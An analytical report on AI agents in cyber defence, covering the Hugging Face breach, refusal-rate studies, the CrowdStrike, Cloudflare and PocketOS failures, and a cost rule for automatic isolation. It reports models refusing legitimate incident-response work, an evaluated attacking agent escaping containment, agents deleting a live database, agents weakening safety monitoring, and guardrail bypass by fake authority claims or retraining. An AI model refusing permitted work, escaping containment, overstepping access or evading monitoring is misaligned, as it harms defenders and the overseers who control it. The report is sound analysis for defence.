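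An experiment on human approval would need to account for both the delay and the judgement that a person adds. Researchers could easily imitate the delay by making the agent wait 20 minutes in some runs and four hours in others. To measure the judgement, they would need real analysts who sometimes reject what the agent proposes. A test of delay alone would measure the harm from slow review but not the mistakes that review prevents.

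Some runs should contain no attacker, only odd but harmless events such as an employee logging in on holiday, to show how often each defender isolates a healthy machine. In every run, the researchers would record which machines the attacker reached, what it stole, and how long legitimate users went without a service.

The test would need many runs but could still be affordable. Running each of the first four arrangements 150 times would take 600 runs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so at that price the attacker would cost about $101,000, slightly less than Team Atlanta spent in DARPA's final. The defenders' models and the analysts' time would add to that. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how to weigh an hour of lost service against a stolen file. If lost service didn't count, an autonomous defender could get a perfect score by making every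 server unreachable, as it did on the 30-machine network.

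## When the model itself refuses to help a defender

The defending agents in those experiments ran on models that did the work they were given. But when the model-sharing site Hugging Face investigated a break-in to part of its systems by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026, the commercial models it first used refused much of the work.

### What AI did for Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes two uses of AI in its response. A language model was already separating real signals from everyday noise in the company's security records, and several of those signals together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events left by the attacker. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and distinguished real damage from decoys. The company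 says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of a panel discussion, describes the saving as about one day's work instead of three or four. That is plausible, because reading 17,000 events at 30 seconds each would alone take about 142 hours, or three and a half working days for a team of five.

All of this was reading and analysis, so a read-only agent could have done it. The Hugging Face disclosure describes no other work by AI. OpenAI (2026) writes a little more loosely that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" detected and stopped the activity, which could mean agents also helped with containment. Either way, the case is good evidence that an agent can be very useful to a defender without permission to change anything.

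The log was full of the attacking agent's monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, malicious programs that hide themselves. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, reports for the SANS Institute that even after the analysis, Hugging Face could not tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that the attacker was a combination of its own models, which it was evaluating with their refusals reduced.

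### A delay outside the model

The attack lasted from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". This change suggests that serious signals had not been reaching people quickly at weekends.

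Lee attributes another delay to the attacker's early probing, which produced only weak signals, each below the level at which Hugging Face's system would have escalated it. A pager doesn't shorten this delay, because the system doesn't escalate signals that weak. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that published the post-mortem, recommends detection that connects activity across agents, accounts and systems instead of judging each alert separately. A read-only agent can also make these connections.

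An agent with authority to isolate machines might have shortened the attack over the weekend, but only once the signals were strong enough to act on. The disclosure doesn't include the time of the first serious alert or the first human response, so we can't tell from it how many hours such an agent would have saved.

### The refusals

Hugging Face began the log analysis with leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the blocked work included malware analysis and incident response. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but Forlini, citing the company's later, longer account, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

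The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it contained, inside the company.

None of these accounts gives the time lost to the refusals. The delay could matter a good deal in another case, because a company can't cancel stolen credentials selectively until it knows which ones the intruder took. But a team can still investigate after a refusal. Lee compares investigating with AI to riding an electric bicycle and investigating without it to riding an ordinary one. By the SANS panel's figures, losing the AI altogether would have added two or three days to the investigation.

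Hugging Face called this "the asymmetry problem", since no usage policy bound the attacker while guardrails blocked the company's own investigation. It did not yet know who the attacker was. OpenAI had loosened the restrictions on the attacking models for a test, an option criminals don't have. Criminals can use open models instead, but defenders can too, as Hugging Face did. The difference was mostly in timing, because an attacker can reject any model that refuses before the attack begins, whereas Hugging Face discovered the refusals during an emergency.

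Preparation can remove most of that disadvantage. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but says this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The Cloud Security Alliance, whose briefing drew on a meeting of nearly 700 security chiefs, compares such a model to a retainer with an incident-response firm. It also tells security chiefs to check that their fallback model can analyse malicious code, and to practise for a refusal in the middle of an investigation.

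A small company may find this hard. Hugging Face works with AI models every day and had the hardware to run a large one. In the comments under its disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for companies without such hardware, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small machines at modest cost. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but a company could test a candidate model in an afternoon by giving it the records of an old incident. It could also hire an outside response firm that has already tested one.

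### How often models refuse defenders

One company's experience can't show how common such refusals are. Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, tried to measure this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (March 2026). They analysed 2,390 language-model requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

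The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6 per cent. Open-weight models can therefore also refuse requests, which is another reason to test a fallback before relying on it.

The rates varied widely by task:

| Task | Reported refusal rate | Rough correction |
|---|---|---|
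| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% | 31% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% | 26% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | 19% |
| Incident response | 18.9% | 16% |
| Log analysis | 0% | 5% |
| All requests | 12.2% | 12% |

The correction is needed because the researchers identified refusals with software that searched for set phrases. One was "potentially malicious", so a helpful answer about finding potentially malicious files would have counted as a refusal. That probably inflated the figure for malware analysis in particular.

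Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The software had flagged 50 per cent of them as refusals and the people flagged 35 per cent, and the two agreed on 80 per cent. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged responses weren't refusals, and that five of the 100 others were. If the software made errors at the same rates throughout the study, then

corrected rate = 0.05 + 0.6 × reported rate

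Campbell and colleagues call their refusal rates upper bounds, which is probably right for system hardening and malware analysis. On this estimate, though, the overall rate hardly changes, because the missed refusals roughly offset the false ones. The error rates surely differ between tasks, so the corrected figures are only approximate. Even so, a model that refuses a quarter of requests about malware is unreliable during an attack.

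In the study, no log analysis requests were refused, yet Hugging Face was analyzing a log when its requests were blocked. The students' requests were probably very different from Hugging Face's log. A log of a real attack is full of attack code, but someone can ask how to search a log without including anything dangerous.

### Telling the model you are authorised

Campbell and colleagues also found that defenders gained nothing by saying they were authorised. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that included a phrase such as "blue team" or the competition's name, and 11.6 per cent of those that didn't. Words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", raised the refusal rate more, from 11.2 to 30.5 per cent. The models refused half of the requests that contained both kinds of wording.

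The researchers suggest that a claim of authority may mark a request as sensitive, or may resemble the false claims attackers use to get around guardrails. Both explanations are reasonable. A model cannot check whether "I am authorised to do this" is true, and an attacker can type the same sentence.

The evidence for the effect of claiming authority is weaker than the evidence for the refusals themselves. Based on the published rates, only about 135 of the 2,390 requests contained a claim of authority, and only about ten contained both a claim and an attack word, so the 50 per cent refusal rate for requests with both represents about five refusals. Students may also have mentioned the competition more often when asking for something that sounded dangerous.

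To separate the effect of claiming authority from that of the task, the researchers reworded refused requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. But a model may respond differently to the same request a second time, so some of those requests might have succeeded if the researchers had resent them unchanged. The paper reports no such comparison. One of its example requests is also for a tool that tries default passwords across a network, which would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The results seem to show that claiming authority doesn't reliably help, but they are weaker evidence that it makes refusal more likely.

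Refusals could be a bigger problem for agents than for people. A student who is refused can rephrase the question or look up the answer, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report a task as complete while the system is still exposed. Designers can reduce this risk by having the agent record every refusal and pass the task to another model or to a person. The study did not test agents. The researchers mention comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but give no result, so it is unknown how much the refusals hurt the students.

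### Are newer models more helpful?

All three models in the study date from 2024. Evidence on newer models is patchier, but it gives no sign that the problem has gone away. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 questions on biology and cybersecurity, the model refused nearly 100 per cent of them. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of tasks, including science questions it had flagged as cybersecurity or biology.

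These rates aren't comparable with the 12.2 per cent from the student competition, because the questions were different and Vals AI's weren't necessarily ones a defender would ask. When Fable 5 refuses a request because its safeguards flag it as about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says users see this switch every time it happens.

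An agent's owner could still miss the switch. On Agents' Last Exam, the change to Opus 4.8 came mid-task and appeared in a separate log entry rather than in the response. A company could read an agent's intrusion report without realising that a weaker model had written part of it. The weaker model may not be enough either, as Hugging Face had trouble with both Opus and Fable.

The evidence that OpenAI's models refuse defenders is one developer's claim, reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), that the Chinese model Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards doesn't show how often the model refuses defenders, because it covered only requests that the model was supposed to refuse. OpenAI would also have to publish the refusal rate for legitimate requests. Campbell and colleagues recommend that all developers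 measure refusal rates for both kinds of request.

### Why developers keep the guardrails

Developers restrict help with cybersecurity because defenders and attackers both start by looking for a program's flaws. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because they were so much better at finding these flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 only when it was confident that new guardrails would keep those skills from people who would misuse them.

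The Hugging Face incident is a reason to keep guardrails as well as to criticize them. The models that attacked the company were running with reduced refusals, and OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally stop high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The ordinary safeguards might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI has promised stronger protections during future evaluations.

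David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, drew the opposite lesson from the incident. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He has a point about tasks that open models can already do. If anyone can download GLM-5.2 and have it explain a piece of malware, a refusal by Opus delays a defender and protects almost nobody. The argument doesn't extend to skills that only the strongest closed models have, because a refusal there denies attackers help, at least until open models catch up.

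Guardrails that followed this distinction would allow more analysis of past attacks and remain strict about creating new ones. The distinction would sometimes be unclear, since an attacker could also use the analysis to improve malware. But Hugging Face's log contained code that the attacker already had, so explaining it to the victim would have helped the attacker little.

### Access for verified defenders

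Developers' main remedy is to check who the defender is and then relax the restrictions, or to give chosen defenders access to a model before everyone else. This addresses the problem Campbell and colleagues found with claims of authority, because the developer verifies the customer outside the conversation and the model doesn't have to determine whether a claim in a request is true.

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the attack and says it is helping the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. OpenAI encourages other defenders to apply, but its announcement gives no entry requirements or waiting time. It also reports no results, so it doesn't show whether the programme has helped Hugging Face.

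This remedy came late for Hugging Face, which got into the programme only after it had been attacked, even though it is one of the best-known companies in AI. A less prominent company could hardly expect to apply, prove its identity and get approval while an intruder was moving through its network. As Lee puts it, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Earlier admission to OpenAI's programme also would not have helped with the refusals Forlini describes, because those came from Anthropic's models. A defender has to get access from each developer whose models it might need.

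Anthropic used early access when it restricted its first Mythos-class model. Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months before the public got Fable 5. That head start is useful but short. At the median patching time of 43 days that Verizon measured, a defender would probably fix a flaw found on the first day before the public release, but probably not one found in the fourth week. Organisations without early access get no head start, although they benefit if those with access fix flaws in software that everyone uses.

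Wider access would help more defenders but also add risk, because anyone who steals a verified account gets a less restricted model. A hospital with two IT staff may need help more than a bank does, but is less able to protect its account. Developers therefore have a security reason to prefer large, well-run organisations, which excludes many of those with the weakest defences. To reach them, developers could verify incident-response firms and let those firms use the model for their clients.

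Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". He has a commercial reason to say so, because his company's business is sharing open models, but his own staff had also just needed an open model. Gadi Evron, who edited the Cloud Security Alliance's briefing and co-wrote the 2025 essay on autonomous hacking, recommends getting access to both commercial and open models. That seems the most sensible policy for any company that can manage it, because an open model protects against refusals and commercial models may be better at harder work.

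Nobody can judge these programmes properly without comparing verified and unverified defenders. A developer could give both groups the same incident records, then publish how many of each group's requests its models refused and how long each investigation took.

### Teaching models to attack in order to defend

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that developers should go further than relaxing refusals, and should deliberately build attacking skill into AI agents and use it for defence. Their argument starts with the cost of an attack. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets or used crude tools on everyone else. An AI agent makes a tailored attack cheap enough to try on thousands of organisations, even if it usually fails.

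If *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of a successful attack and *c* the cost of an attempt, the attacker makes money on average whenever

p × V > c

Suppose an attempt costs $50 and one in 200 succeeds. An attacker can then profit from any group of victims worth more than $10,000 each, which includes many small businesses. If the cost falls to $5, victims worth just over $1,000 become profitable too.

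Zhuo and colleagues then argue that developers' safeguards can't stop this. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data doesn't remove a model's general ability to reason about code. Attackers can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals, or divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless. If attacks will come anyway, defenders need to know which flaws attackers can exploit, and the most direct way to find out is to try exploiting them first. Companies already pay human testers to do this.

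They propose three safeguards of their own. Developers would test what each version of an attacking agent can do, then use the results to decide where it may run. The most capable agents would work only in isolated, audited test networks. Developers would use what these agents learned there to train separate defensive agents to detect attacks, find their causes and suggest patches, and would release only the defensive agents.

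Zhuo and colleagues consider several objections, including that attackers may not adopt AI agents widely because the agents are unreliable. They reply that criminals have often adopted unreliable tools once the tools were cheap enough, and the spread of AI attack frameworks in autumn 2026 has largely proved them right. Their answer to the worry that the skill will reach the wrong people is weaker. They concede that limiting it to responsible researchers would be a significant challenge, and suggest strict access controls.

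Five months after the paper appeared, the Hugging Face incident made a related objection much stronger. OpenAI was measuring attacking skill in what it called a "highly isolated environment", for the kind of purpose the paper recommends, and its models still reached another company's live systems without a criminal having to steal anything. If a leading AI developer couldn't keep such models inside a test network, a plan that depends on many organisations doing so is dangerous.

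Ciaran Martin, who directs a network of security leaders at SANS, called the incident a failure of testing and containment, which implies that better engineering could prevent a repeat. He may be right, but then the better containment should come before the more capable attacker, and the paper's proposals present the two together.

The argument is also stronger for some kinds of defensive work than for others. An agent that looks for exploitable flaws in a company's software before an attack clearly benefits from knowing how to exploit them. But Opus and Fable refused to read a record of what an intruder had already done, a job Hugging Face managed with a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

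## What a wrong defensive action costs

A defender loses time when a model refuses to help, but a defensive program that takes the wrong action can stop the business it is supposed to protect. The largest case so far began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they depended on.

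### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs on each of a customer's computers, watches for signs of an attack and blocks harmful activity. Besides releasing new versions of the program, CrowdStrike frequently sends it files of patterns to look for, so it can recognise new attack techniques quickly. The faulty update was one of these files.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern, introduced in February 2024, that defined 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. Testing missed the mismatch because every test pattern accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never read it. The tool that checks pattern files before release was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. On 19 July a new pattern required Falcon to examine the 21st input, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read a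 value that didn't exist.

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It can monitor and block more from there, but a fault can crash the whole computer, which most programs can't do when they fail. This part also loads early when the computer starts, to catch malware that does the same, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start each of these computers in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a 48-digit key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had also crashed. At 15 minutes per machine, 20 technicians would need more than three 40-hour weeks to repair 10,000 computers. About 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows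 installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

Parametrix (2024), which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It disrupted about a quarter of them and cost each affected company an average of $43.6 million, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix also said that the worldwide cost could reach $15 billion, as Semafor reported. These are rough estimates from the week after the outage. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that under 1 per cent of Windows machines crashed, and explains that the effects were wide because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services.

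CrowdStrike's staff, not an AI agent, wrote and released the update, and the company treats these pattern files as separate from the AI models in Falcon. The outage is therefore not evidence about whether an agent's judgement is good enough. It shows how much damage a small mistake can do when privileged software acts on every machine at once, and an agent with authority over a whole network could act just as widely.

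CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers could not delay them. It now sends each file to a small group of machines first and lets customers choose when to install it. If the first group had been 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staging delays protection for everyone else, but an extra hour harms only the customers attackers target with the new technique during that hour.

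### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two similar failures in late 2025. One of its defences uses a machine learning model to score how likely each website visit is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, Cloudflare automatically updates the list of traits that the model considers and sends it to the whole network. On 18 November, a database change filled the list with duplicates (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The list then exceeded the 200-trait limit in the software that routes traffic, and that software failed. Many websites showed error pages for about three hours.

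Some customers were still using an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every visit a score of zero, as though every visitor were a bot. For those who had told Cloudflare to block bots, the blocking rules worked as intended but relied on the wrong scores, so they turned away large numbers of real people.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. The network was fluctuating because only part of the database had changed, so good and bad lists alternated. A defensive agent could easily have made the same mistake, and blocking traffic in response would have made the outage worse.

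Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers caused the outage of 5 December while trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They were rolling out the main protective change gradually, but during the rollout they switched off an internal testing tool using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. This triggered an old programming error, and sites that accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

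The change reached the whole network within a minute, and automated alerts followed two minutes later. Reversing it took another 21 minutes. An action that takes a minute to undo may therefore cause damage for much longer, because people first have to work out what to undo. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's own security controls slowed this work in both outages by keeping staff out of tools they needed.

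Cloudflare needs to respond quickly to new attacks, but it concluded that changing its whole network almost instantly is useful but "rarely necessary". It decided to release configuration changes in stages and reverse them automatically if a stage fails, as it already did for new software. Staged releases are slower, but they don't require a person to approve every step.

### An agent that deleted a database

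An AI agent with permission to change systems can do this kind of damage without a software fault. In April 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, and deleted the company's live database and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

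This was a coding agent with no defensive role, but a defensive agent that restores machines from backups may need similar access. Tom's Hardware reports that the hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. Railway also broadened its policy of waiting 48 hours before deleting data. Such a delay protects customers even when neither the agent nor its owner realises an action is dangerous. It would work well for deleting a suspicious account, for example, because a defender can suspend the account at once and delete it days later.

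Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products that control what agents can access. The count shows that PocketOS was not an isolated case, but estimating how often agents cause such damage would also require knowing how many were in use.

### Provoking an agent or capturing it

Mistakes that an attacker deliberately provokes are harder to plan for than accidental ones. If a defensive system disconnects any machine that appears to have an intruder, an attacker may be able to cause an outage just by making healthy machines look suspicious. The faster the system acts, the sooner the outage would happen.

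Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, an employee's design and not an official framework, includes some protection against wrong defensive actions. Its AI agents investigate and recommend responses, while fixed rules outside the language model decide which ones are allowed. The rules permit only listed responses with limited privileges, and a person must approve any high-impact action. Text hidden in a log should never be treated as an instruction to isolate a device.

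That would stop an attacker from giving the agent orders, but false evidence is harder to exclude because the agent has to draw conclusions from its logs. A company can require evidence from two independent sources before the agent isolates a machine, and can limit how many machines it isolates in an hour. These measures slow the response to a real, fast-spreading attack, so the company has to weigh that delay against the harm of wrongly isolating machines when it sets the limit.

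An agent with wide permissions is also a valuable target for attackers, as the Five Eyes agencies' example of the purchasing agent shows. An approval step helps only if the agent can't approve its own requests or change the rules about what needs approval. Agents can also weaken defenses without an outside attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

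### When to act without waiting

A simple rule can help a company decide which actions should wait for approval. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *H* the extra harm from a real attack while the company waits, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. On average, waiting costs *pH* and acting at once costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting at once is better when

pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

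p > C/(C + H)

The amounts in these two illustrations are invented:

| | Illustration 1: isolating a laptop | Illustration 2: stopping a payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on a false alarm (C) | $500 | $2,000,000 |
| Extra harm from waiting (H) | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Threshold, C/(C + H) | About 2.4% | About 67% |
| Average cost of waiting if p is 50% | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Average cost of acting at once if p is 50% | $250 | $1,000,000 |
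| Better choice if p is 50% | Isolate it at once | Wait for approval |

The company should isolate the laptop even if the alert is probably false. It could isolate up to 40 healthy laptops for every one with an intruder and still lose less than if it isolated none. It should stop the payment system without approval only if it expects to be right at least twice for every time it is wrong.

Chismon's tests of reach, impact and criticality mostly help estimate *C*. *H* depends on how long approval takes and what the intruder can do in that time. If an analyst on duty can approve actions quickly enough to cut *H* for the laptop to $1,000, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. The same agent could therefore reasonably have more authority at night than during the day. *C* can also change with the hour. If stopping payments early on a Sunday costs only $200,000, the threshold for the payment system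 falls to about 17 per cent.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each alert separately, but errors can repeat across many machines. If a faulty update makes an agent misjudge 1,000 laptops on the same morning, their users all have to wait for the same help desk. The cost of each mistake might rise from $500 to $5,000, which would raise the threshold to 20 per cent. A thousand alerts may also look like overwhelming evidence of an attack, even if they all have the same innocent cause. Rubeus had a similar problem in 2016, when its patches harmed several services at once.

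The average cost of a false alarm can also hide rare catastrophes. Suppose one in every 10,000 mistaken isolations cuts off a laptop that controls machinery and causes $50 million of damage. That adds $5,000 to the average and raises the threshold from 2.4 to about 22 per cent. The company could isolate thousands of laptops before it discovered this risk. If it couldn't survive a $50 million loss, the average understates the danger, and the company should exclude laptops that control machinery from automatic isolation.

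Waiting can be catastrophic too. If one real intrusion in 100 turns into a $10 million ransomware attack while the company waits, *H* rises by $100,000 and the laptop threshold falls to about 0.4 per cent. A company that counts only the catastrophes its own agent might cause will set the threshold too high.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, but the uncertainty often doesn't matter. If the chance of an intruder on the laptop is somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent, the company should isolate it. The decision is harder for the payment system, because a plausible range of 50 to 80 per cent includes the threshold. An overconfident agent is a worse problem. If it reports 90 per cent confidence but its alerts are right only 60 per cent of the time, stopping payments would cost the company an average of $200,000 more per alert than waiting.

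The rule also assumes that the person who reviews the alert makes the right decision. If a tired reviewer approves the action for half of all false alarms, waiting saves only half of *C*, and the threshold for the payment system falls to 50 per cent. If the reviewer approves everything, there is no reason to wait, though improving the review would usually be wiser.

### How often are alerts false?

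Mohsin and colleagues cite false-positive shares of 80 to 99 per cent, which would put *p* for an ordinary alert between 1 and 20 per cent. The laptop threshold of 2.4 per cent is within that range, so the company should isolate the laptop at once if 90 per cent of alerts are false, but wait if 99 per cent are. These shares cover alerts of many kinds, so a company would need its own figure for the alerts that lead to isolation.

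The case for letting an agent act depends heavily on how well it can first investigate alerts with read-only access. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real. Isolating a laptop for every alert would cost $495,000 in false alarms and save $200,000. If the agent investigates first, rules out 90 per cent of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses one real alert, 99 false alarms and nine real alerts remain, so *p* rises from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Isolating those 108 laptops would cost $49,500 in false alarms and save $180,000.

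Investigation doesn't always show whether a detection is a real attack. Cisco describes 117 detections of attempts to get past the login on network cameras. All followed the same pattern, yet about 55 per cent were labelled "likely true positive" and the rest "likely false positive". Cisco sells security products, and one group of detections is weak evidence about false alarms in general. But it shows how hard it can be to estimate *p* even for very similar events. If *p* is 55 per cent, a company should isolate a laptop at once but not stop its payment system.

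An estimate based on a tool's past accuracy can also become wrong overnight. On 30 April 2026, an update to Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, made it report certain DigiCert root certificates as malware. For those alerts *p* was zero, however reliable Defender had been the day before. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that Defender removed some of the DigiCert certificates, and that IT teams had to work out whether the alerts came from a real intrusion or a fault in Defender.

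### Automatic actions that are narrow and reversible

Antivirus software, the most familiar kind of automatic containment, has removed or quarantined suspicious files without human approval for decades, mostly because each action affects little and users can usually restore the file. After the certificate error, Microsoft corrected the detection, and Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, told customers that another update should automatically restore any certificates Defender had removed. This error was much easier to reverse because the affected computers could still download the correction, unlike many of those that crashed in 2024.

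When an agent isolates a laptop by mistake, the security team can undo the error more easily if the agent has left a connection through which they can reach the laptop. If the agent cuts every connection, someone may have to visit each machine in person, as technicians did after the CrowdStrike update.

Cloudflare's software release system sends out new versions several times a day, starting with traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, and can automatically reverse a release when it detects a problem. Both outages in late 2025 came from changes that bypassed this system. This is some evidence for taking small automatic steps with automatic reversal, although a bad release usually gives clearer signs of failure than a laptop that the agent has wrongly isolated.

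CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* quotes Gonen Fink, an executive at Palo Alto Networks, who thinks companies can fully automate their response to known threats and leave new ones to people. His company sells such automation, but this split makes sense if an accurate detector makes *p* high for known threats. However, it doesn't account for *C*, so known malware on the payment server may still require human approval.

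These accounts describe individual successes and failures, and none gives an error rate for automatic isolation. For that, a vendor would have to publish how many machines its product isolated, how many of those were healthy, and how long users waited to get them back. It would also have to report the attacks its product missed, since a product that almost never isolates anything will rarely isolate a healthy machine.

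### Who gets the blame

Responsibility for the CrowdStrike outage is still disputed. Delta Air Lines says the outage cost it $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, and disrupted travel for 1.4 million passengers. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that a judge let the airline's case go ahead in 2025, including a claim of computer trespass. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the company either to win or to pay only "single-digit millions of dollars". His argument relies partly on liability limits in the companies' contract, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

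Insurance covers only some of the rest. Fortune (2024) reported two forecasts of total insured losses, which together ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion. Insured companies may also have to fight for payment. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer argues it owes nothing because others have already fully compensated the airline. CrowdStrike's investors alleged that executives had misled them before the outage, but a judge dismissed their case in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026).

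If CrowdStrike's lawyer is right, a vendor might pay less than 2 per cent of the damage its mistake did to a customer like Delta. A vendor that pays so little for an outage but loses sales whenever its product misses an attack has a reason to make the product act too readily. The risk of losing customers after an outage weakens this incentive but may not remove it. The customer should therefore set its own thresholds for when the product acts.

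Security staff have the opposite incentive, as Chismon's joke about the board suggests. Paul Nguyen of the security company Permiso told CRN that staff whose response cuts off the chief executive's email are "worried about getting fired". If a breach follows, an analyst who waited can at least point to a procedure that required approval.

Suppose an analyst expects ten times as much blame for a dollar lost in an outage she caused as for a dollar lost to an intruder. Wrongly isolating the laptop then feels to her like a $5,000 mistake instead of a $500 one, so she isolates it only if the chance of an intruder is at least 20 per cent. When the chance is between 2.4 and 20 per cent, she leaves the laptop connected even though isolating it would be better for her employer. The managers who set an AI agent's permissions also have jobs to lose, and they may build the same caution into its rules.

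A dispute over an Amazon outage shows how blame can shift from an agent to the people who gave it access. In December 2025, a tool that helps Amazon's cloud customers track their spending failed in one region for about 13 hours. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers had let an AI coding agent make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejects this account and blames user error in the form of "misconfigured access controls". Both explanations could be true, since an agent can carry out a bad decision only if someone has given it permission to do so. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

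Blaming whoever granted an agent access encourages people to grant less of it. That suits an agent that doesn't need to delete anything, but it can leave a defensive agent unable to isolate a laptop at 3 a.m. A company can reduce this bias against granting access by setting thresholds for isolation in advance and having a senior executive approve them. If the company allows isolation at a 5 per cent chance of an intruder, an analyst or agent that isolates a healthy laptop on those odds has followed the policy.
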